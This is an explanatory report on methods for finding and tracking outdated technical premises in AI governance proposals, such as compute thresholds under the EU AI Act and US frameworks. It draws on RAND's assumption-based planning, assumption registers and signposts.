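# Methods for detecting outdated technical premises in AI governance research

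## What a technical premise is and how it goes out of date

AI governance is the work of deciding how governments, companies and other bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Its researchers propose measures such as licensing schemes, reporting duties, treaties and company safety policies. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a governance proposal as anything that aims to secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks by governing how people develop or deploy it. The paper points out that every such proposal has assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for it to work.

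A technical premise is a claim about how developers build AI, what it costs or what it can do that must be true for a governance proposal to work. For instance, some plans for limiting dangerous AI depend on governments spotting a large training run by the size of its computing cluster, which works only if training needs a large cluster. In May 2026 MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, published *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper on whether such plans would still work if developers can spread training over many sites.

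### Technical premises, institutional premises and value judgements

Proposals also depend on institutional premises, such as the assumption that a regulator will have enough skilled people. Researchers check these against budgets and headcounts, because evidence about chips or test scores has no bearing on them. Four of the five American proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examined need a government with the talent for technical tasks such as standard-setting, and four need an auditing industry able to inspect advanced systems. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had a staff of 36, days before the EU gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand access to the most advanced models.

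A value judgement, such as that government should have the main say over advanced AI and industry a lesser one, does not go out of date because of technical events. But authors mix value judgements and technical premises in the same sentence. For example, Narayanan and colleagues found that most of their five proposals assume that frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) could present severe catastrophic risks that are important to mitigate. This assumption combines a technical question, whether AI could cause such harm, with a question of values, whether the harm would matter enough to act on. The answer to the technical question may change from one year to the next, so anyone looking for outdated premises has to separate it from the value judgement and test it.

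That still leaves more technical premises than anyone could check. Assumption-Based Planning, a method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for the US Army around 1990, offers a way to choose among them. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title calls these assumptions load-bearing. One Army plan assumed that American troops would fight alongside those of other nations. This assumption was prominent but not load-bearing, because the plan would stay the same if they fought alone. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it depended on that assumption.

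A premise is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false within the period that the proposal covers. The period matters because Dewar and colleagues treat an assumption as something planners project to hold for a certain time. They deliberately left truth out of their definition, noting that the claim that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks sounds like a fact but rests on indirect measurement. An outsider's estimate of how much computing power a company put into a model also rests on indirect measurement if the company keeps the model's details secret.

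### How computing power becomes capability

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output. In pretraining, the first, general stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights to make it better at predicting that data. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

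Post-training then refines the result. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks has become an especially important form of it. The model attempts a maths problem or coding task, a program checks the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

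Inference is the running of a finished model. A developer or customer can also use more computing power at this stage, by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Raising performance this way is called inference scaling. The distinction between training and inference matters because the training paradigm, the main method by which leading developers turn resources into capability, has been shifting. For about a decade, that method was larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

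The developer of a trained model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them for anyone to download and run. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. This makes some technical premises false. Narayanan and colleagues read SB 1047, a bill proposed in California in 2024, as assuming that a developer can completely shut down a model, which is impossible when copies are on other people's machines.

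Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip makers, by contrast, advertise speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks.

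People disagree about which operations belong in the total. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and the generation of synthetic training data. Neither method counts the computing power customers use to run the finished model.

### Why rules came to rest on training compute

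A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, above which a law or policy imposes extra duties on a model or its developer. It depends on the premise that training compute is a good enough stand-in for what the model can do.

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. Scaling laws, which are regularities observed in past training runs, link more compute to lower loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each link is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes compute as a proxy, but limits the claim to "the current deep learning paradigm".

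Policymakers accepted a crude proxy mostly because the better ones were hard to use. A regulator cannot test a model's capabilities before the model exists, but a company planning a large training run knows roughly how much compute it will use. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model's design. A developer cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, since with given methods that produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so the threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final pretraining run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on an assumption about chip rental prices that they called rather optimistic. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that only a handful of companies then made models in the top category.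 Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to work as a first filter, with later capability tests determining what a developer must do.

Three well-known rules use this idea. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can also classify a model this way on other grounds. The 10^25 threshold was still in the Act as of 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government has since rescinded it. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025),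 California's SB 53 combines a 10^26 threshold with a revenue test to determine which firms must disclose information to the public.

A single threshold therefore depends on several premises, and they can fail separately. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. This fall in price steadily weakens the premise that only a few rich firms will cross the threshold, but it does not affect the premise that compute is linked to capability.

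### Four ways a premise ages

The simplest way for a premise to go out of date is for a number in it to change. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* put the doubling time for the complexity of software tasks that AI agents can complete at seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR tracks the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose a proposal calls for a review every two years. Between reviews, the tasks models can handle would become about eleven times longer at the February rate and about a hundred times longer at the November rate. A two-year cycle that looked prudent under the first estimate starts to look reckless under the second.

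The compute threshold also depends on a figure that has changed. Heim and Koessler counted only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Ord writes that by 2025 xAI had reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in making Grok 4. Counting only pretraining would miss about half the total compute for a model like that.

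A stand-in can also stop tracking what it stands for while every number in the rule stays accurate. Ord gives the hypothetical example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under both the European and the American thresholds, that performs like a model trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can be worth three to ten times more pretraining. Four such steps multiply to between 81 and 10,000, a range that includes his thousandfold gain, though he adds that the gains often level off after a few steps. *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls the result a "threshold decoupling gap". A regulator who audits only training compute will find nothing wrong, because the developer's figure is correct.

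A technical premise can go out of date when the thing being regulated changes form. The AI Act attaches its duties to models that a company places on the European market, which suits developers who train a model and then sell it. Developers now also use models internally. Ord, writing in October 2025, read the Act as requiring no oversight until a model reaches the market, so that a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Under either reading, a proposal that equates the most capable model with the most capable product should be re-examined. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a related shift among researchers, some of whom now want rules based on the capability profile of the deployed system, including its tools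 and inference budget, instead of the model's training compute.

The hardest case to catch is a claim that stays true for a new reason. Ord still expects the most capable models to be those that rely on large amounts of compute, so a 2023 proposal that said the same would pass a fact-check today. But in 2023 the grounds for the claim were the scaling laws for pretraining, and now they include reinforcement learning and inference as well. The evidence cited in the old proposal no longer supports the claim, and a researcher who treats bigger pretraining runs as the sign of rising capability will miss gains from the other two sources. In a military parallel, Dewar's team noticed in 1987 that a proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption of a lasting American lead in long-range weapons. He writes that the assumption later became "more secure (if somewhat less relevant)", and a yes-or-no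 check of whether it still held would have missed the loss of relevance.

### Why the author often notices last

Authors are poor at noticing when their own premises fail, even though they are best placed to know what their proposals depend on. Dewar explains that planners state their assumptions at the start, but as the plan goes well, the assumptions become so routine that nobody in the organisation thinks to challenge them. He recalls a manufacturing company whose plans, in late 2000, assumed that the economic boom would continue. When his team raised this with the head of planning, he seemed taken aback. He agreed to think through a downturn or two, but the market turned before the company had finished. Dewar and colleagues had earlier warned about judgements that come to be treated as "facts", which they thought were the most likely source of serious disruption.

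A careful author can state a premise and still misjudge how quickly it could change. Heim and Koessler said that pretraining might become less crucial to what a model can do, and that compute would then be a worse guide. They expected this to happen gradually, but OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in the same year. A later writer who cites their paper to support a threshold can also easily repeat the conclusion without mentioning that it depends on pretraining remaining crucial.

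Governance documents also lack prompts to recheck their premises. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aircraft certification, reports that no current AI governance instrument specifies the events and dates after which its claims expire and who must then recheck them. It calls this default "implicit permanent validity". That description is slightly unfair to the AI Act, which obliges the Commission to amend the 10^25 compute threshold when technical change makes this necessary. But Article 51 doesn't specify an event or value that would make an amendment necessary, so the duty has little effect until somebody notices a change. The detection lag is the time between a premise becoming false in practice and governance research taking account of it. European legislators had the Act open for amendment in May 2026 and left the compute threshold unchanged.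 According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October, the problems they set out to fix included missing technical standards and the slow set-up of national authorities.

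## Finding the premises a proposal depends on

Few governance proposals list their premises. A bill sets out who must report what, but readers have to work out what would need to be true about AI for the reports to be useful. Anyone checking a proposal for outdated premises first has to identify them, usually in a text that somebody else wrote. RAND's assumption-based planning offers a detailed procedure for this, although it was designed for organisations examining their own plans.

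### The five steps of assumption-based planning

Dewar's 2002 book explains the method with a plan for a dinner date on a restaurant patio. The planner first lists the plan's assumptions: the guest is free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening will be warm, and the car will start. The planner then picks out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is far more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

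The other three steps deal with the assumptions that remain. The planner chooses signposts, which are warning signs such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. Shaping actions, such as booking the table or having the car repaired, make an assumption more likely to hold. Hedging actions, such as asking a neighbour in advance about borrowing a car, prepare for an assumption failing.

Finding and sorting the assumptions is useful even if the planner stops there. In 1995 an American general asked RAND to do only that for Force XXI, the US Army's concept for its operations in the early 21st century, leaving the rest to Army planners.

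The method needs a fairly finished text. According to Dewar's 1993 report, the assumptions behind a plan's trade-offs are less likely to show if the plan is tentative or ignores limits on resources. The method therefore works better on a bill with numbers and duties than on a statement of principles.

Evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar writes that the method typically uncovers one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. But according to the 1993 report, following a single plan over time proves little without a competing plan to compare it with.

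*Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, an outside comparison with risk-management methods by Iley and Bil, found two gaps in the method. It has no explicit step for reviewing assumptions after planning ends, and none for identifying why an assumption might fail. The criticism about review is fair, and it matters a great deal for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The criticism about causes is weaker, because the 1993 report tells planners to record the different ways each assumption could fail.

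### Reading a text for what it leaves out

The best place to start is the actions a proposal calls for. Dewar's 1993 report recommends looking for statements that reflect a choice. An army that stresses attack over defence is probably responding to something about the world, but it would promise to produce excellent soldiers in any world. In AI governance, "developers should act responsibly" is equally uninformative. A duty to notify the government before training is more useful because the author chose that moment over others, such as the day of release, and the reader can ask what about AI makes it the right one.

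Dewar, Isaacson and Leed's *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* turned this advice into a nearly mechanical procedure. Military plans tend to describe the future world in one part and the organisation's actions in another, so it is hard to see which belief supports which action. The RAND team noticed that most of the Army's statements of both kinds contained "will", and a few others contained "can", "may", "must" or "therefore". They pulled out these sentences, separated claims about the world from planned actions, and tried to match each action to a claim that justified it.

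A claim with no matching action usually meant that the Army had not yet decided what to do, or that the claim didn't matter. An action with no matching claim pointed to a hidden assumption. For example, the Army planned better measures to stop soldiers firing on their own side, but the team found no stated reason for this. They inferred that the planners expected that friend and foe would be harder to tell apart on a sparsely occupied battlefield and that the public would tolerate fewer casualties.

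The same procedure works on a bill. The actions are in the sentences with "shall" and "must", and any claims about the world are likely to be in the preamble, the findings or the definitions.

RAND's analysts read the Force XXI documents closely, talked to the main author, and listed 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones. When they asked Army planners what was missing, the planners added about three dozen more, including the assumption that the Army could afford Force XXI.

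The claim that a plan relies on an implicit assumption is harder to defend than the same claim about a stated one, because the author can deny it. The 1993 report suggests building a case from three kinds of evidence: the places where the plan relies on the assumption, the damage if it were false, and the absence of any discussion of what to do then. Speeches, testimony, earlier studies and the authors themselves can also help. The Force XXI team asked the concept's authors about the implicit assumptions it had found, and they generally acknowledged them and supplied several others. A governance researcher can at least write to a proposal's authors and ask what they assumed.

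Plans also introduce new assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper rival by refitting its factory in a novel way. The company now depends on equipment arriving on time and perhaps on stable interest rates, neither of which was part of the original problem. Similarly, a compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it, so the rule depends on the assumption that they cannot get the same capability with less of the compute it counts.

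### Testing which premises matter

A researcher can test whether a proposal depends on a premise by supposing the premise false. This test can rule out most of the premises a text states openly. In an earlier RAND study of Army doctrine, the analysts and the doctrine's writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Dewar's 1993 report prints nine of them as examples and remarks that only the implicit ones were arguably important. A researcher who collects only the stated premises of an AI proposal could easily end up with a long list that contains nothing worth checking.

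The researcher tests whether a premise is vulnerable by looking for events that would be a change from today, could plausibly happen within the period the proposal covers, and are relevant to it. The 1993 report warns against underestimating how quickly change can come. It also warns against dismissing a change as irrelevant, as Swiss watchmakers did after they produced the first digital watch and decided it was a curiosity.

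Experts find it hard to stop extrapolating from the present, so RAND asked 16 of them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Their task was to choose ten yes-or-no questions whose answers would let them work out the Army's role in the new world. Each question revealed something an expert thought might have changed, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman. Someone waking in 2031 to judge a compute threshold might ask whether the best models still come from the largest training runs, or whether a stolen model would run on a home computer.

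The two tests may require different people. According to the 1993 report, knowledge of the organisation is crucial for finding its assumptions, but outsiders are almost better at imagining how the world could change.

If too many premises remain after both tests, the researcher can rank them by risk, roughly the importance of each premise multiplied by the probability that it will fail within that period. The 1993 report advises against cutting the list early, because the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe had once seemed an obvious item to cut.

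### What five American proposals assume

Assumption-based planning began as a way for one organisation to strengthen one plan. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues (2008) considered using it to compare rival strategies. In November 2025, Narayanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a similar comparison for AI governance, using a simpler method of their own.

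One way to find a proposal's premises is to break it down with four questions: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how to govern. Most of the assumptions come from the links between the answers. The answer to "why" implies a view of which risks matter and who should have the main responsibility for oversight. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether the proposal needs an actor to have skills or powers that it may lack. Comparing "how" with "why" and "what" shows whether the chosen tools would achieve the aim. For instance, a proposal that relies on incident reports needs a consistent way of reporting incidents.

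The CSET team chose proposals that made concrete recommendations, mostly about frontier AI, and that came from different kinds of author:

- *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (October 2023), mostly an account of the company's internal safety policies.
- *Zero Trust AI Governance* (August 2023), in which three civil society groups call for tougher enforcement of existing law and put the burden of proof on companies.
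- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which 24 scholars recommend safety standards, disclosure to regulators and possibly licences.
- SB 1047, the California bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.
- The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (April 2024), a short outline by four US senators.

All five proposals assume that companies' disclosures about AI development are useful. They also need standards for managing risk and a way for developers, users and government to share information. Four proposals need skilled officials, outside auditors, and developers who can turn high-level guidance into practice. Four need ways to enforce compliance and monitor AI's effects, and three need a system for reporting incidents.

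The proposals agree much less on which techniques work. Only two or three, and not always the same ones, assume that it is effective to prevent model theft, watermark AI output, trace harms back to an AI system or monitor who is using large amounts of compute. Identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm is hardly a technique, but it is the only one with wider support, shared by four proposals.

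The counts help decide what to check first, since a false premise shared by four proposals can weaken all four, but they don't show whether the premises are true. Narayanan and colleagues say they are not judging the proposals' merits. They mention doubts about watermarking and the auditing industry but don't test each assumption against evidence. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) goes further on a narrower subject, the written instructions that developers give a model to govern its behaviour. It identifies two assumptions behind policies on these instructions, that people can infer a developer's intent from the text and that they can use it to predict how the model will behave. Its review finds that neither assumption reliably holds.

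The CSET study has other limits for someone looking for outdated technical premises. Most of the assumptions it finds are institutional. A blank cell in its tables means only that a proposal doesn't explicitly address an assumption, so the tables may omit premises that an author took for granted. The team also left out when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. The team adds that it is unclear whether authors thought their assumptions already held or would hold later, which makes it hard to judge how vulnerable the proposals are.

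The study is also partly out of date, because the team drafted it before California passed SB 53 and analysed the more comprehensive bill that failed. The team expects a proposal's assumptions to outlast its details. This seems right for the need for auditors, but less so for premises about compute, which have become outdated quickly.

A newer tool, described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), scores how strongly a policy emphasises each of five goals, including national security and civil rights. The scores don't cover whether the policy would work or what it assumes, so two bills with identical scores could depend on very different assumptions about AI. The paper also reports that commercial language models' scores for legislation vary with the model and the prompt. Extracted premises may vary in the same way, so a researcher who asks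 a chatbot for them should run it several times and check every item against the text.

### Making developers state their assumptions

Outsiders have to reconstruct premises because no one requires insiders to write them down. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes such a requirement for safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Where regulation relies on these tests, developers would have to publish and justify each assumption behind them, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop.

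To test an existing model, evaluators list ways it could cause harm, design a proxy task to stand in for each dangerous task, and see whether the model can do the proxy tasks. To conclude from a poor result that the model is safe, they have to assume that they considered every relevant threat, that a model failing the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one, and that their tests brought out everything the model can do.

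Forecasting the dangers of future models takes more assumptions. Developers watch for precursor capabilities, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven conditions for this to work:

- The evaluators have considered every threat relevant to the next models.
- The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
- A model cannot become dangerous without first acquiring the precursors.
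- The evaluators draw out the precursors fully when they test for them.
- The gap in compute between precursor and danger is large enough for a test to fall within it.
- The evaluators are tracking everything that raises capability.
- Their forecasts from this information are accurate.

The condition about tracking applies directly to compute thresholds. Barnett and Thiergart say total training compute is not enough, and that evaluators also need to track changes in architecture, data quality, training set-up and algorithms.

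They think evaluators could justify some of these assumptions where the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators can try to match what a malicious person would know. They see no current way to justify several of them for AI systems acting on their own, including the assumption that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Their rule would halt high-risk development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, so it could stop a lot of work immediately. A government that rejects this consequence could still adopt the duty to publish.

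Developers know more about their own tests than any outsider, so a published list would greatly reduce researchers' guesswork. But a developer facing a halt has a strong reason to word its assumptions so that reviewers will accept them. The proposal also covers only evaluations, so it would not make a legislature declare its premises, such as the belief that serious risk starts at a given amount of compute.

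### Extracting the premises of a compute threshold

The senators' framework is a good exercise because it is short and uses a compute threshold to define frontier AI. In the breakdown by Narayanan and colleagues, companies that sell or rent computing power would report large purchases or uses of it. Developers would notify an oversight body before starting to train a frontier model. The body would issue tiered licences for deployment, based on tests of whether a model raises the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also study new developments and report to Congress to keep the framework appropriate as the technology advanced. The duties on cybersecurity and built-in safeguards have their own premises, which would need a separate list.

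We can find the framework's premises by asking what must be true about AI for each action to achieve its purpose. If the framework has to work for five years, until April 2029, this gives eight premises.

| Premise | Action it supports | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable by April 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that could seriously help a weapon maker takes more training compute than the threshold | Using the threshold to decide which models the framework covers | Yes: dangerous models below the line would escape licensing | Yes: better methods and inference scaling reduce the training compute needed |
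| The most capable models of the day depend on very large amounts of compute | Regulating compute at all | Yes: the framework would need a different basis | Less so: Ord still expected this in 2025 |
| Few developers train models above the threshold | Licensing models one at a time | No: Congress could fund more staff or raise the line | Yes: compute keeps getting cheaper |
| Developers know before training starts that a model will cross the threshold | Notice before training | No: the duty could begin when the running total crosses the line | Yes: developers may add large amounts of reinforcement learning later |
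| A run above the threshold is large enough for a single compute provider to notice | Reports from compute providers | Yes: these reports are the main check on developers who give no notice | Yes: developers may spread training over many sites |
| Tests before release show how much a model could help a weapon maker | Tiered licences | Yes: the licences depend on the results | Yes: evaluators may fail to draw out the model's full ability |
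| A model's abilities stay close to the level found in those tests | Relying on the licence after release | Yes: licences would have to expire or depend on use | Yes: users can add tools and inference compute |
| AI changes slowly enough for Congress to act on a report before the report is out of date | The duty to study and report | Yes: someone else would need the power to change the rules | Yes: METR's measure of task length was doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026 |

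The premise about the speed of Congress came from an unmatched action, the framework's provision for reports to Congress. These reports help only if Congress can respond in time. This premise is partly about how Congress works, so the researcher would have to check it against the legislative calendar as well as data on AI.

The first two rows split a looser premise, that compute tracks capability, because its two parts can fail separately. The best models could keep using enormous amounts of compute while a smaller model, trained well below the threshold, became good enough to help somebody make a weapon. The framework would then still cover the best models but miss a dangerous one.

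Sorting can mislead if the researcher considers each row alone, as the premise about the number of developers shows. On Heim and Koessler's figures for computing costs and falling chip prices, a 10^26 FLOP run that cost $70 million would cost about $13 million five years later, so many more firms could afford it. Congress could respond by raising the threshold, so this premise is not marked as load-bearing in the table. But a higher threshold would leave more models below it, which is safe only if the premise in the top row holds by some margin. Narayanan and colleagues describe similar dependencies among assumptions but leave a full analysis outside their study.

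Five of the eight premises are both essential to the proposal and at risk of becoming outdated, but these risks are not independent. Inference scaling could undermine both the premise that dangerous models take a lot of training compute and the premise that a licensed model stays as capable as it was when tested.

The premise about testing differs from the others because, according to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody has fully justified it yet. A researcher should record it as unproven, so that later readers don't assume it was sound in 2024 and has since become outdated.

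### How extraction goes wrong

Attaching each premise to an action, and dropping those with no action attached, keeps a list of premises from growing too long. In the Force XXI study by Dewar and colleagues, everyone seemed to agree that the Army would stop shrinking towards the end of the century, but it wasn't clear what the Army should do differently as a result. The most common temptation is to list everything, but every plan depends on premises as basic as the continents staying where they are. Dewar's 1993 report gives 2,000 as an example of clearly too many assumptions. A list is too long if readers could strike out most of the entries without changing the proposal.

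Leaving out premises that everyone in the field accepts is a more dangerous error and harder to see. Governance researchers read the same papers and talk to the same people, so they rarely mention the beliefs they all share, either in proposals or in reviews. In the years before reasoning models, one such belief was probably that a model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends. One sign of this error is a list that contains only premises critics already dispute.

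Dewar suggests showing the list of assumptions to someone with a different background, with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". Newcomers then tend to add whatever seems obvious to them, and he reports that this reveals some of the most critical hidden assumptions. For an AI proposal, the newcomer might be a chip engineer or someone who runs a data centre.

In a workshop template from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, participants mark each of a list of commonly held assumptions as credible, uncertain or vulnerable under several scenarios. They then rewrite the vulnerable ones as "robust" assumptions that hold in every scenario. The marking is useful, but the rewriting can make assumptions vague, because that is the easiest way to make them hold in every scenario.

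Vague wording causes the most trouble when someone later tries to check a premise. The CSET tables include the assumption that compute thresholds are a useful proxy for performance and risk. This wording suits a comparison of five proposals, but almost no evidence could refute it, since a proxy can be useful to some degree even when it is often wrong. A researcher can test the wording by asking what result would persuade the proposal's author to give up the premise, and the premise needs rewriting if nobody can name one.

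A usable version for the senators' framework would be: "Until April 2029, no model trained with less compute than the threshold will match the best model of April 2024 on an agreed test of weapons-related biology." This specifies a measure, a comparison and a date, so a single model could prove it false. It is narrower than the original belief, because a model might pass the biology test and still be of little use to a weapon maker. The researcher should record both versions and note why the test is a reasonable guide to the broader one.

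## Keeping an assumption register

An assumption register is a list of premises that somebody keeps up to date after the researcher finishes it. Each entry records a premise, the evidence for it, a sign that would show it no longer holds, and the name of the person who watches for that sign. Government analysts already keep similar records for statistical work. The UK's *Assumptions and decision log guide* offers them a template with 17 fields for each assumption.

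There is very little evidence that registers improve governance research. The guide, still an alpha draft, argues that a missing assumption can badly distort an analysis unnoticed, but it reports no comparison of teams with and without a log. Dewar's 1993 report judges assumption-based planning by whether planners find it useful, which measures satisfaction more than accuracy. A better test would compare the detection lag of similar proposals with and without registers, but nobody seems to have run one. The main argument for a register is that a short one takes little effort to keep.

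### What each entry contains

An entry starts with an ID and the exact claim, including a number and an end date. Filling in the numbers can expose a bad claim. The biology claim drafted earlier for the senators' framework was that no model trained with less compute than the threshold would match the best model of April 2024. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, as in California's SB 53. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that leading models of that spring, such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the claim would already have been false on the day the senators published. The claim needs a different standard of comparison, such as a fixed test score that biosecurity experts consider dangerous.

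The next field records what depends on the claim. Under the UK guide, analysts should cite the document or line of code where they apply an assumption. For a bill, they would cite the clause. The guide also has a field for other assumptions the entry relies on. For the senators' framework, the entry on the number of models above the threshold should point to the entry on dangerous models below it.

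Each entry should record the date of the data as well as the date of publication. For example, Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP describes the situation in mid-2025. A researcher who cites it in December 2026 without that date presents figures about 18 months old as current. The entry should also name the version of any measure it uses. METR has revised its time-horizon tasks once, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones, so part of a change in scores between versions may come from the tasks rather than the models.

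Confidence is how likely the claim is to hold until its end date, and it should be recorded with a reason. It differs from the quality of the evidence, because a researcher can have excellent evidence that a premise is weak. The UK guide also distinguishes the quality of an assumption from the sensitivity of the results to it. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative and explains each one. It estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but calls the figure speculative, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A register that included only the central figure would place the model above a 10^26 FLOP threshold when it may be below.

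Each signpost needs a source to watch, since a signpost is useless if nobody publishes the figure. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how the largest developers divide their computing power between research, training and inference. A researcher who assumes that training matters most could watch the share going to inference.

An entry also needs an owner, the date of the last check and the date of the next. The UK template has fields for reviewers inside and outside the team, but none for a person who monitors the assumption between reviews. It also has no fields for a signpost or for the action to take if the assumption fails, so a governance researcher has to add them.

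The action needs to be specific enough for someone to estimate how long it would take. Dewar's 1993 report compares this time with the warning that the signposts are likely to give. The organisation can wait if the warning is long enough, but otherwise it should consider acting now, before the assumption has failed. For example, a licensing body that needs a year to recruit biology testers, but expects only three months' warning that it will need more of them, should start recruiting before the signpost appears.

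### Writing signposts

Dewar's 1993 report defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. A clear indication must be unambiguous and genuine. RAND's planners had trouble finding an unambiguous one when they imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Neither one UN intervention nor three in the next four conflicts would prove the change. The team concluded that planners have to weigh the instances for and against a change and judge when the evidence for it is convincing.

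A signpost such as "open-weight models are catching up" has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. A usable signpost would be "the gap falls below four months in two successive estimates". Requiring two estimates guards against a single odd result.

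A signpost should also be hard to fake. A developer that wants to avoid a threshold has a reason to report a low training figure, so the register should pair that figure with an outside estimate. According to Dewar's 1993 report, most assumptions are likely to need several signposts anyway, because they can fail in more than one way.

Some of the best signposts appear well before an assumption fails. The oil company Shell once considered a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. An informal European agreement limited the Soviet share of the market to 35 per cent, and Shell's planners worried that a political thaw would end it, so they listed possible Soviet reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, long before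 cheap Soviet gas could reach the market. The account, which the 1993 report takes from a book by Peter Schwartz, doesn't cover what Shell did next, so it shows that such a signpost is possible but not that it helped Shell.

The length of training runs could serve as an early warning for a premise about growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs have contributed about a third of total scaling since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run lengths level off, compute growth may slow, although developers could compensate by using more chips.

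### Events or the calendar

Somebody also has to decide when to check the entries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed this question for risk models. A risk model breaks a possible harm, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, into parts and estimates the probability or damage of each. These estimates depend on assumptions about how often attackers try, how much expertise each step takes and how well defences work.

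The paper recommends recording the assumptions behind each parameter, with their evidence and confidence levels. When new information arrives, the people maintaining the model can then see which assumptions it has most likely overturned. The workshop identified incident databases, threat intelligence and logs of how attackers use AI models as useful sources. Participants generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt updates, and that fixed dates alone are not enough. The paper gives four plausible triggers:

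- A developer releases a significantly more capable model.
- Someone documents a new kind of attack campaign.
- Evaluators publish the results of a new capability test.
- A core assumption of the risk model fails.

The paper argues that a team that updates only on a fixed schedule will update too little when things change quickly and waste effort on checks when nothing important has changed. Participants did not agree on how often to update.

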